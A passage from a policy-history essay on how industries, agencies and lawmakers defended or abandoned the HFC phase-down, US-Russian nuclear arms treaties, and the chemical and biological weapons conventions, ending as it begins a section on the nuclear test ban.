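Equipment makers had their own reasons. A refrigeration system has to suit its refrigerant, so a new refrigerant means redesigned products, new production lines and retrained installers. A company that does all this early wants its competitors to have to do it too. Such companies are scattered across the country, which helped the Act win unusual support from both parties (Chemnick 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*).

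Much of the lobbying ran through the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, formerly the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

### A mandatory cut in supply and an optional limit on use

The AIM Act cuts the supply of HFCs on a fixed schedule. Congress based the cuts on the American market of 2011–2013. Companies may now make and import 60 percent of that baseline, and the limit falls to 30 percent in 2029 and 15 percent in 2036. The law requires the EPA to carry out these cuts even if the agency opposes them.

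The Act separately provides that the EPA "may by rule" restrict the use of HFCs in particular kinds of equipment, after considering costs and the availability of substitutes. In October 2023, under President Biden, the EPA did so for more than 40 categories of product, mostly by setting a maximum GWP for the refrigerant in new equipment. The deadlines generally fell between 2025 and 2028. Owners did not have to replace working systems and could continue to repair them.

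The use limits were meant to lower demand for HFCs as the supply shrank. If supermarkets stop buying machines that need HFCs, more is left for equipment that is harder to convert.

In May 2026 the EPA (2026) relaxed the requirements for seven kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket systems | GWP of 150 or 300 from 2027 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
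| Remote condensing units, common in smaller food shops | 150 or 300 from 2026 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Cold storage warehouses | 150 or 300 from 2026 | 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Small cooling systems for making semiconductors | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 |
| Laboratory centrifuges and shakers | Limits from 2026 | Limits from 2028 |
| Home and light commercial air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Installation deadline of January 2026 | No installation deadline |
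| Refrigerated shipping containers | Limits apply down to −50 °C | Limits apply down to −35 °C |

Some of these changes were uncontroversial. A container maker had told the EPA that no permitted refrigerant could keep blood plasma cold enough, and the agency agreed. The dispute was mainly about the changes for food businesses, listed in the first three rows.

The EPA estimated that its changes would save equipment owners $976 million by 2050, after discounting future savings at 3 percent a year. That is equivalent to $56 million a year, or about 16 cents per American. The estimate includes savings from cheaper equipment but does not quantify manufacturers' lost investment, higher HFC prices or extra emissions. The agency said it did not rely on the estimate to make its decision.

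EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet for the public, went much further, claiming that grocery stores could not have afforded equipment to store perishable food under the 2023 rule. The contractors' association PHCC (2026) and its allies replied that the limits on commercial refrigeration could not have raised grocery prices because they had not yet taken effect when the EPA proposed to relax them.

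### Rising demand under a falling cap

The industry mainly argues that the EPA has allowed demand for HFCs to rise while the law still forces supply down. The law's cap on supply measures HFCs by their warming effect, so a kilogram of refrigerant with a global warming potential (GWP) of 1,400 uses more than nine times as much of the cap as a kilogram with a GWP of 150.

Suppose a new supermarket system holds 1,000 kilograms of refrigerant and leaks a fifth of it each year (both numbers are invented). At the relaxed limit, the first fill uses the equivalent of 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the national supply, and topping it up uses another 280 tonnes a year. At a limit of 150, the figures would be 150 and 30 tonnes. A system bought in 2027 will still need topping up in 2029, when the national supply halves.

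The resulting shortage also affects people who never bought such a system, because a household repairing an older air conditioner uses the same supply. The EPA acknowledges that its rule may raise HFC demand and prices, including for users in other sectors. According to PHCC, the agency's analysis projects refrigerant prices 12 to 24 percent higher by 2029. The wholesalers' association, HARDI (2026), puts the extra refrigerant cost at nearly $8 billion and the total cost at $13 billion, but it published no calculation for these totals, and its members have an interest in a high estimate.

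Manufacturers also complain that they can't recover money they spent to meet the old deadlines. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, had tripled the workforce at a factory in Georgia and hired in Virginia and Iowa. Lennox told the EPA that it had millions of dollars in raw materials for orders that customers would cancel after a delay. John Hurst, who directs the Alliance, told Chemnick that the EPA was "rewarding the companies that did not invest".

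The two complaints partly conflict, but both can be true. If HFC prices are about to rise steeply, supermarkets have good reason to buy low-GWP systems now, and Hillphoenix should still find customers. HARDI itself says that many food retailers are already moving to such systems. But a supermarket that chooses an HFC system keeps the whole saving on the purchase, while other HFC users bear most of the resulting increase in HFC prices. Supermarkets may also doubt that the 2032 deadline will hold, now that the EPA has moved the earlier one.

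### Supermarkets, states and Alta

Supermarkets had more at stake in the 2023 rule than refrigerator makers had in the end of CFCs, because the rule affected the cost of the whole system, not just the refrigerant. EPA's *Petitions for Reconsideration and Judicial Review* lists a December 2023 suit against the rule by an association called Food Marketplace, Inc. Supermarket executives stood beside Trump when he announced the relaxation of the rule on 21 May 2026. In a joint statement that day, carried in HPAC's *AHRI* (2026), the Alliance and the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), which represents more than 300 manufacturers, criticised the chains that had supported the relaxation.

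The lawsuits went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges to national rules of this kind. Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* lists five suits. HARDI, PHCC and the Air Conditioning Contractors of America (ACCA) filed the first on 24 June, and AHRI and the Alliance sued the next day. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, filed a suit on 20 July that it described as aligned with the industry. Eighteen states, the District of Columbia and New York City sued a day later.

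All eighteen states had Democratic attorneys general. Factories spread across the country may have helped to pass the Act in 2020, but Georgia, Virginia and Iowa, where Hillphoenix had hired workers, did not go to court to defend the limits.

The fifth suit came from Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that thinks the EPA relaxed the rules too little. Alta builds refrigeration systems for cold storage warehouses, which got a limit of 700 while supermarkets got 1,400. ALTA (2025) asked for more time under California's separate refrigerant rules to redesign its systems for refrigerants below 150, and argued that state and federal regulators had both misclassified cold storage warehouses. Alta and a trade association are challenging the cold storage part of the 2026 rule. Alta has also asked to join the other case on the EPA's side, as have Food Marketplace and three other associations.

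Alta's position shows how the same deadlines can divide an industry, because they were worth money to a firm that had already redesigned its products but were a burden to one that had not.

In August, the associations asked the court to expedite the case. Cheuk (2026), in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*, reports that their timetable would allow arguments by December and a ruling as early as 2027. Under the AIM Act, a rule limiting use cannot take effect until a year after the EPA issues it, but the agency interpreted that provision differently and made this rule effective after 60 days. If the court rules after the year has passed, it may find the associations' claim on this point moot. The litigation was still open in November, when McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reported on Alta's suit.

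The broader claim, which the states are also making, is that the EPA acted arbitrarily and violated the Act. The manufacturers' spending is relevant to this claim because lawyers treat it as a reliance interest, which an agency must consider when it changes a policy. But the agency doesn't have to give that interest priority, and the EPA maintains that it weighed these interests alongside everything else. Courts may therefore require officials to consider a policy's beneficiaries and still let the officials decide against them.

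### The challenge to the Act itself

The associations fighting the EPA over the use limits were also helping it defend the supply cuts against a challenge from Choice Refrigerants, a small Georgia company. Choice argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its power to the EPA by letting the agency decide who receives HFC allowances. The company said the EPA's method had given more than a fifth of its market share to others. Allowances based on past market share had won the support of established producers, but the dispute over dividing them also led Choice to challenge the whole statute.

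The D.C. Circuit (2023) had already rejected a similar argument, although it struck down two EPA measures on HFC distribution. AHRI and the Alliance joined the new case on the EPA's side. Early in 2025, after the change of administration, the EPA asked the court to pause the litigation. The parties supporting the rule opposed the pause (Climate Litigation Database, *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*). The court upheld the allowance system that August.

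Choice then petitioned the Supreme Court. West Virginia and 20 other states urged the justices to hear the case, according to ACHR News' *21 States, Other Prominent Parties File SCOTUS Briefs in Choice Refrigerants Case*. HARDI and PHCC urged them not to, as did the Trump administration in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2026). The Court declined on 22 June 2026, and Crowell & Moring (2026), the law firm for AHRI and the Alliance, announced a Supreme Court victory. However, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (Clark, 2026) notes that the justices gave no reasons. They turn down the great majority of petitions, so the industry's brief may have made no difference.

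The United States also remains in the Montreal Protocol. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention, but neither the Protocol nor its Multilateral Fund was on his list. Kigali, which the United States ratified in 2022, therefore still binds it. Membership doesn't guarantee American contributions to the Fund, because Congress votes on that money separately. Leaving the treaty would not by itself end the supply cuts, because the AIM Act, a domestic law that Congress passed before the United States ratified Kigali, requires them.

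### What the defenders achieved

The first three of the five questions have clear answers here. The AIM Act and the 2023 rule enlarged the industry's stake by giving companies dates to build and hire for, though some of that stake predated the Act because HFOs already existed. The companies already had associations with lawyers and members across the country. When the EPA moved to relax the limits, they submitted objections, spoke at its hearing and then sued.

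They did not stop the EPA from relaxing the limits on food businesses. Solstice, which makes HFC alternatives, had proposed shorter extensions as a compromise, but the EPA gave food businesses five or six more years. The agency left most of the 2023 rule in place, and the strict limits on food refrigeration return in 2032. Industry pressure may account for some of this, but in many of the categories that the EPA left alone, manufacturers had already switched, so there was little to gain from relaxing the limits.

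Legal form explains more here than it did with the two Medicare laws. The same companies defended the use limits and the supply cuts against challenges in the same year, but only the use limits were weakened. The EPA could relax those by itself, while only Congress could change the supply schedule. The agency calls the Act "inherently inflationary" and promises to keep the cost of living "as low as legally possible", which suggests it would have gone further if it could. The industry may therefore have influenced the outcome most in 2020, when it helped persuade Congress to put the cuts in a statute.

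On the fifth question, the companies' interests mostly match the regime's purpose of replacing HFCs with less harmful refrigerants. But the companies support strict rules only where they are ready for them. HARDI, PHCC and ACCA welcomed the end of the installation deadline for older air conditioners because the deadline would have left their members with stock they couldn't sell. ACCA also complained that the delay would increase pressure for a rushed move to highly flammable refrigerants, a class that includes the hydrocarbons that replaced HFCs in German refrigerators in the 1990s.

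## Nuclear arms treaties and the US arms control agency

Nuclear arms treaties have no substitute producers to defend them, because nobody sells a replacement for a banned missile as a company can for a banned refrigerant. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, kept at least one treaty on their missiles or missile defences in force from 1972 until 5 February 2026, when the last one expired. For the first 27 of those years, the US government also had an independent agency whose main job was to argue for such limits.

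### Why Kennedy kept the agency separate

President Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961. He and his advisers had rejected both the State Department and the Defense Department as a home for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* (1997). Its writer, Spurgeon Keeny, was a former ACDA deputy director who led the association, which campaigns for arms treaties. State's diplomats cared most about relations with client states, and Defense looked for security in building weapons. *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham 2008) gives an example of the problem at State. Pressing Pakistan about its nuclear programme damages relations with it, so the bureau in charge of those relations objects and usually wins.

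ACDA's director therefore reported to the president as well as the secretary of state and could take a dispute straight to the White House. The agency was always very small, but its first leaders were well connected. William Foster, the director, had been deputy secretary of defense, and his deputy, Adrian Fisher, had been the State Department's legal adviser.

ACDA's best-known achievement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The State Department then wanted a nuclear force shared with NATO allies, and it strongly opposed ACDA's plan. ACDA argued for the treaty almost alone inside the government, then led the American side of the negotiations in Geneva. Its work gave President Johnson the option of going ahead over the objections of major allies, which he did. Graham, a former ACDA general counsel, thinks the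 treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. Former officials tend to think well of their agency, but the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), which calls ACDA a shadow of its former self, also credits it with the treaty.

### The price of a Senate vote

Many agencies acquire clients who defend them, as farmers defend the Department of Agriculture. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) had none, because a lower risk of nuclear war benefits everybody and gives no particular group a reason to lobby. It relied on supporters elsewhere in government. In 1973, after Senator Henry Jackson criticised the agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the Nixon White House cut ACDA's budget by 30 percent. A new director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt the agency within a few years. Congress saw ACDA as its own creation and protected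 it for many years.

The Stimson Center found that by 1992 arms control expertise had spread through the government, most arms control ambassadors worked for the State Department, and experienced staff were leaving ACDA. In 1993 the government considered merging the agency into State. Graham recalls that the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Energy Department supported ACDA's independence and only State opposed it. ACDA survived, although its support in Congress had weakened.

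Tierney (1995) argued for closing the agency in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In Tierney's view, the Cold War was over and the existing treaties would take decades to carry out, so too little was left to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. Tierney also thought it wrong in principle for the government to employ advocates of arms control, because arms control is only one way of protecting the country. Under the proposal, other departments would take over most of the work, and two small independent commissions would check compliance and watch for the spread of weapons.

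Tierney had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993. Keeny writes that during the Reagan years the agency's leaders were as often opponents of arms control as advocates. A president who disliked ACDA's mission could fill the agency with people who shared that view, so even its former staff were not a dependable constituency.

Keeny's main objection to abolishing ACDA was that presidents would hear fewer options. Graham later pointed to the George W. Bush administration, which abandoned or weakened several agreements after ACDA was abolished. But that administration could have sidelined ACDA or put sceptics in charge of it, as Reagan had. Graham's better argument is that a neglected agency keeps its structure, so somebody like Iklé can revive it. Reassembling one from offices inside the State Department is much harder.

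After Republicans won Congress in 1994, Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, set out to merge ACDA and two other agencies into the State Department. ACDA's last director, John Holum, fended this off in 1995 with help from President Clinton and Vice President Gore. But the administration wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention by early 1997, in time for the United States to help shape its inspection system, and Helms could hold up the vote. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA's independence had to end. Holum asked the agency's senior officials whether to negotiate or fight, and they all said to negotiate.

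Helms later took credit for abolishing ACDA, which the administration had given up to get another part of the arms control regime. But the Arms Control Association's *'Not with a bang but a whimper'* (1999) notes that Clinton's two secretaries of state had also wanted the merger, which made the agency easy to give up. Congress put the necessary provisions in a huge spending bill, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999 with almost no public comment.

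ACDA's officials used what leverage they had to preserve its access. A new under secretary of state would attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and could write to the president through the secretary of state, who could add comments but had to forward the letter. Clinton confirmed the seat at those meetings in a 1998 directive, but a later administration could lose interest in it, and according to Graham the next one did. That administration merged State's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005. The Obama administration moved several offices back out of the merged bureau in 2010.

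In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged the two bureaus again. The under secretary who inherited ACDA's role used to oversee three bureaus and now oversees five, including those for counterterrorism and narcotics. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported officials' fears that arms control would get less attention from senior leaders and lose specialists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the changes could strengthen the work, depending on staff and money. According to The Dispatch, State laid off 1,350 people across the whole department that summer. The Arms Control Association protested the merger in *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*, without effect.

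DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, defends the merger in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. DiNanno told senators that the old bureaus had often been at odds and that the new one was already producing results. The first results DiNanno listed were agreements on civilian nuclear power, which DiNanno expected to be lucrative for American companies. Those companies may one day defend the bureau for its help with exports rather than for its arms control work.

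### Paying for military consent

The political scientists who founded arms control theory around 1961 worried whether governments would accept arms control as part of security policy, whether anyone could detect cheating, and whether the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argued that events had mostly settled these worries but that arms control had still produced poor results. Between 1971 and 1980, the decade of SALT, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled.

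Miller put much of the blame on American domestic politics. A president first has to get the departments to agree on a proposal, and then needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, so 34 senators can block it. Senators listen to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, which gives the military a lot of influence while the government is still deciding what to propose. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests but settled for a partial ban in 1963 because the Joint Chiefs would not support a full one. Nixon did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads in SALT I, partly for the same reason. Miller concluded that any agreement that gets through this process will be modest.

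Presidents could also win support for a treaty by backing new weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs supported SALT I on the fairly explicit condition that Nixon support a broad programme of new strategic weapons. The resource effect here benefits the wrong constituency, because the money goes to those who build what the treaty limits. A new submarine or bomber gives contractors, workers and members of Congress a reason to keep it in production, and the weapon may outlast the treaty by decades.

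New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, shows the bargaining in detail. In December 2009 all 40 Republican senators and one independent wrote to Obama demanding modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Obama Bails Out Arms Reduction Treaty by Dramatically Increasing Nuclear Weapons Budgets*. That was seven more senators than were needed to defeat a treaty. Obama sent New START to the Senate in May with a ten-year plan to spend $80 billion on warheads and the laboratories and factories behind them, plus $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. Linton Brooks, who had run the weapons complex under Bush, said "I'd have killed for that budget", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

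That was not enough for Jon Kyl, the Republicans' second-ranking senator, who said in August 2010 that the necessary commitment could cost up to $10 billion more (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START*, 2010). In November the White House offered another $4.1 billion. On 20 December Obama wrote to Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican who had expressed support for the treaty, that planned spending on the weapons complex now exceeded $85 billion over ten years (Congressional Record, 2010). Two days later the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted against it, and later accused the administration of breaking faith with the Republicans who had voted for it.

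Adjusted for inflation, the promised $8.5 billion a year was roughly a hundred times ACDA's 1995 budget. Foreign Policy in Focus complained that the spending promised to win ratification worked against the treaty's purpose. That may be too harsh, because the weapons were ageing and any president would probably have replaced many of them. The money also helped to secure fifteen years of limits. But it won the support of particular people for one vote and gave none of them a reason to defend the treaty later. BASIC (2018), a security think tank, records that Cold War hawks as well as doves urged ratification in 2010. In February 2026, Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that even a one-year extension would be unwise without inspections.

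### Who gained from the treaties

The treaties did create some jobs. Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let Americans and Soviets inspect each other's missile sites, and in 1988 the Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to do this work. Ten years later it moved the inspectors into a larger agency with many other duties. Most inspectors could expect another assignment if a treaty ended, and serving officers were in no position to campaign for one. During the New START debate, a senator had to make the case for them, with the good argument that the United States had had no inspectors in Russia for more than a year (Congressional Record).

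The Nunn-Lugar programme had more money behind it. From 1991 it paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, often through American contractors, and related projects brought American and Russian weapons laboratories together. It resembled the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund and had influential sponsors in both parties. But in 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement the work depended on, and most of the work in Russia ended the following year. American contractors couldn't change Russia's decision, and they had little need to try because Congress kept funding the programme in other countries. The American laboratories had far more to gain from modernising American warheads than from helping Russia dismantle its own.

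Former negotiators and expert associations have been the most reliable defenders. Treaties gave them careers, and they still testify and write about arms control decades later. Graham, for example, defended ACDA nine years after it closed. Miller quotes an unkind remark that arms control talks had long given diplomats jobs and academics something to write about. But many of these people would have favoured arms control anyway, and they have no factories or large blocs of voters behind them. Miller found the public unreliable. Americans liked arms control in the abstract but were often lukewarm about specific treaties, because they feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union.

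### How four treaties ended

| Treaty | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles | US withdrew, June 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | US withdrew, August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another | US withdrew, November 2020 |
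| New START, 2010 | Capped each side at 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed launchers | Expired, February 2026 |

A president needs the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty if all of them vote, but presidents withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties by their own decision. Opponents of arms control could therefore demand concessions in return for approving a treaty, while its defenders had no vote to bargain with when a president decided to leave one.

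After Bush announced the ABM withdrawal, 32 House members sued, arguing that the president needed Congress's consent. A federal judge dismissed the case without deciding that question. House Democrats objected to the withdrawal from the INF treaty and tried to withhold money for new missiles of the types it had banned. But NATO governments, whose countries the treaty had protected most, agreed with the US that Russia had broken it.

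Open Skies had defenders with a more concrete stake. European allies relied on the flights because few of them had good satellites. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who had commanded the air wing that flew the American planes, co-sponsored a measure supporting the treaty in 2019. Congress also passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the law intruded on the president's powers. President Biden chose not to rejoin, and Russia left in 2021.

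New START allowed a single five-year extension, which Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021. In February 2023 Russia suspended its compliance with inspections, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits on weapons (Breaking Defense, 2026). In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Trump first called this a good idea, but in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires."

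Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, asked the Senate Armed Services Committee two days before the deadline to support Putin's offer. Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles faster than the United States could, and Gottemoeller argued that a year's delay would not hinder American preparations against China's growing arsenal. Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions urging talks with Russia and restraint on American warhead numbers. The administration never formally answered Putin, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

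Some opponents of the extension worried about policy feedback, though they didn't use the term. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) quotes their warning that the extension could "create a political dynamic in which recurring renewals become expected".

### Relations between the great powers

The main rival explanation is that arms treaties depend on relations between the great powers, regardless of which groups exist at home. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, makes a strong case for it in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a defence think tank. He attributes the decline of arms control to the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons, worsening relations with Russia, Russian violations, China's rise and new military technology. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that the countries most in need of arms control are the least able to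 agree on it, because the quarrel that makes them arm also prevents a deal.

This fits the INF Treaty well. From 2005, Russian ministers complained that neighbouring countries could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. According to Edelman, Russia decided around 2008 to develop banned missiles. American officials under two presidents spent more than five years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. By 2020 China, which had never joined the treaty, had more than 1,250 missiles in the banned range. Probably no American lobby could have saved the treaty.

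The ABM Treaty fits less well. The United States left it when relations with Russia were fairly good, and the two countries signed another arms treaty within six months of Bush's announcement. Edelman himself attributes the withdrawal to American leaders' fear of missiles from North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

Miller would add that foreign events often affect arms control through domestic politics. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended SALT II's remaining chance of ratification, but public opposition had already made even sympathetic senators glad to avoid a vote.

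Biden extended New START within weeks of taking office in 2021, even though relations with Russia were already poor after it seized Crimea and interfered in American elections. Five years later, Trump let a Russian offer to keep the same limits lapse. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and stopped inspections, and China had added many warheads. But Trump could still have accepted the offer, and no group in the United States could make refusing it politically damaging. That supports Miller's view that the president's own commitment matters most.

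Nothing has replaced New START. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, and on 19 November 2026 he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). A three-way treaty would be harder to reach than New START was, because China refuses limits while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger than its own. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who worked on arms treaties, told Averre that if China joined, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too (*Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026).

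## Inspectors and industry under the chemical, biological and nuclear test treaties

Unlike the nuclear treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention had industry support. Governments signed the Convention, which bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, in 1993. Many of the ingredients have ordinary uses (thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step), so international inspectors visit commercial plants to check that nobody is diverting them to weapons. American chemical companies helped design these inspections and then lobbied the Senate to accept them. Drug companies fought a similar inspection plan for biological weapons. The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons went along with a ban on nuclear tests in return for research money, but did little to get it ratified.

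### Why chemical companies agreed to inspections

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) had almost 200 member companies, including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. Its president, Frederick Webber, told a Senate hearing in April 1997 that the industry had worked on the chemical weapons treaty for nearly 20 years and had at first shared many of its critics' worries. The biggest was trade secrets, which an inspector can learn from the temperatures and the order of steps in a plant. According to the hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the companies therefore helped write the inspection and record-keeping procedures and tried them out.

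Most firms had little to do under the resulting rules. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department expected about 2,000 American plant sites to file declarations, and more than 90 percent of them needed only a three-page form giving their location and rough output. Some 140 firms that handled chemicals on the treaty's control lists would have to report more. Inspectors would make routine visits to about 40 American sites a year, under agreements negotiated in advance to protect confidential processes. Webber estimated that about 200 sites had both reporting and inspection duties, so on these figures inspectors would visit each one about once every five years.

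Kathleen Bailey, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the same hearing about a practice inspection at a rocket propellant plant. Samples taken outside the building had revealed classified details of the ingredients and the process. Reinsch answered that escorts would control the inspectors' equipment and movements. This did not fully meet the objection, because the samples Bailey described came from outside the building. But the large companies had run their own trials and thought the risk was manageable.

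Chemical companies also had a reputation to protect. The International Council of Chemical Associations, the industry's world body, links its support for the treaty to Responsible Care, its safety programme (ICCA 2023). Yet a CMA executive who lobbied for the treaty said that every senator he visited acted surprised that the industry supported it (Remillard 1997).

### The cost of staying out

The Convention restricts trade with countries that don't join. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading one list of sensitive chemicals with non-members, and for a less sensitive list they needed assurances about how the chemicals would be used. Like the ozone treaty's trade bans, the restrictions were meant to make staying out expensive. By late 1996 enough countries had ratified for the treaty to take effect on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. If the Senate refused,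 the restrictions would fall on American exporters. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a sheet circulated in favour of ratification, gives CMA's estimate that this could put $600 million of sales a year at risk.

That was only about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports, and the estimate came from a lobby that wanted ratification. But inspections were cheap, and the firms that stood to lose sales already had an association in Washington. Opponents agreed that sales were at stake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper against ratification, acknowledged that CMA's members would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out, but it also suggested that CMA might be hoping to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such accusations shameful.

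CMA's support came before the trade penalty, so the treaty did not create that support. The rules did give companies a deadline and, as with DuPont and CFCs, more to lose by changing their minds.

The Senate approved the Convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. CMA's support alone can't explain the result, because the association had also backed the treaty in September 1996, when the Clinton administration withdrew it from a planned vote for lack of support. Between then and the Senate's approval, the former Republican leader Bob Dole came to support the treaty, the trade penalty became imminent, and the White House gave up ACDA's independence. The Stimson Center thought the treaty would probably never have reached a signing ceremony without that agency's prodding. Industry support probably mattered most in answering the claim that the treaty would burden business. Even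 the main small-business federation, which opponents had cited as an ally, denied opposing it (*Business backs the CWC*).

Exporters needed membership in the treaty, but not strict enforcement. After ratification, Congress began weakening the inspections, which *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticized at the time. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Neither provision cost American companies any export sales.

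### The inspectors in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. It has about 500 staff and a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). Its members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. It also supervised the destruction of its members' declared weapons, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. A government that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but none has done so.

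These inspectors are a compliance profession, meaning that their jobs exist because somebody must check the rules. They are well paid, and one recent notice for a mid-level post, OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, offered about $8,700 a month. But their contracts are for fixed terms, and the organisation normally limits staff to seven years in total because its founders wanted fresh expertise and no permanent bureaucracy. The limit also means that few inspectors have a career to lose if the organisation shrinks.

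### Why drug companies opposed the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

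The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, was willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits. Like the chemical companies, its members worried about losing trade secrets, but their risk was greater. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microorganism that it has spent years engineering, and a few cells on a swab are enough to steal it. Because microbes reproduce, the thief would not have to work out how to make more, as someone who stole a sample of an industrial chemical would.

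Visits to biological plants were also likely to reveal less than chemical inspections. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of ingredients, many of which have few other uses in such amounts, so an inspector knows what to look for. But a tank that grows a vaccine strain can also grow a biological weapon, and the operator can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. Vaccine plants also normally contain dangerous organisms. Inspectors might therefore suspect an honest company, and a dishonest one would have a fair chance of passing.

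Drug companies also had no export losses to fear if the United States stayed out. Chemical makers could weigh a small nuisance against $600 million a year in lost exports, but drug companies saw a risk to their most valuable property and almost no benefit from joining. And they had not spent twenty years shaping the procedures, as chemical makers had.

In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial secrets and American biological defence research. Other governments would not continue negotiating without the United States. In December the administration proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

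It is hard to say how much PhRMA had to do with this. The drafters had already let host governments limit what visitors saw, and European governments supported the protocol even though their own drug firms had similar complaints. The administration was hostile to several treaties that year, including the ABM Treaty, and might not have changed its mind even if industry had supported the protocol. But nobody with money at stake was asking it to reconsider, whereas CMA had asked Republican senators to do so in 1997.

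The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. A support unit in Geneva, which had three employees for most of its existence, collects annual reports from member governments, but many don't file them and nobody checks the ones that are filed. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The members met to discuss the accusation but reached no conclusion, and the UN Security Council rejected a Russian request for an investigation. A standing inspectorate might have settled the question, or at least made a baseless charge more awkward to bring.

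No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention in the more than fifty years it has been in force. The convention requires so little of its members that they would gain nothing by leaving, and a government that wants to cheat can do so while remaining a member, as the Soviet Union did. Defending constituencies can hardly be the reason it has lasted.

### What the weapons laboratories got for the test ban

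The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The American weapons laboratories had been among the strongest opponents of such a ban. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore helped talk President Carter out of one, arguing that warheads would become unreliable without testing.

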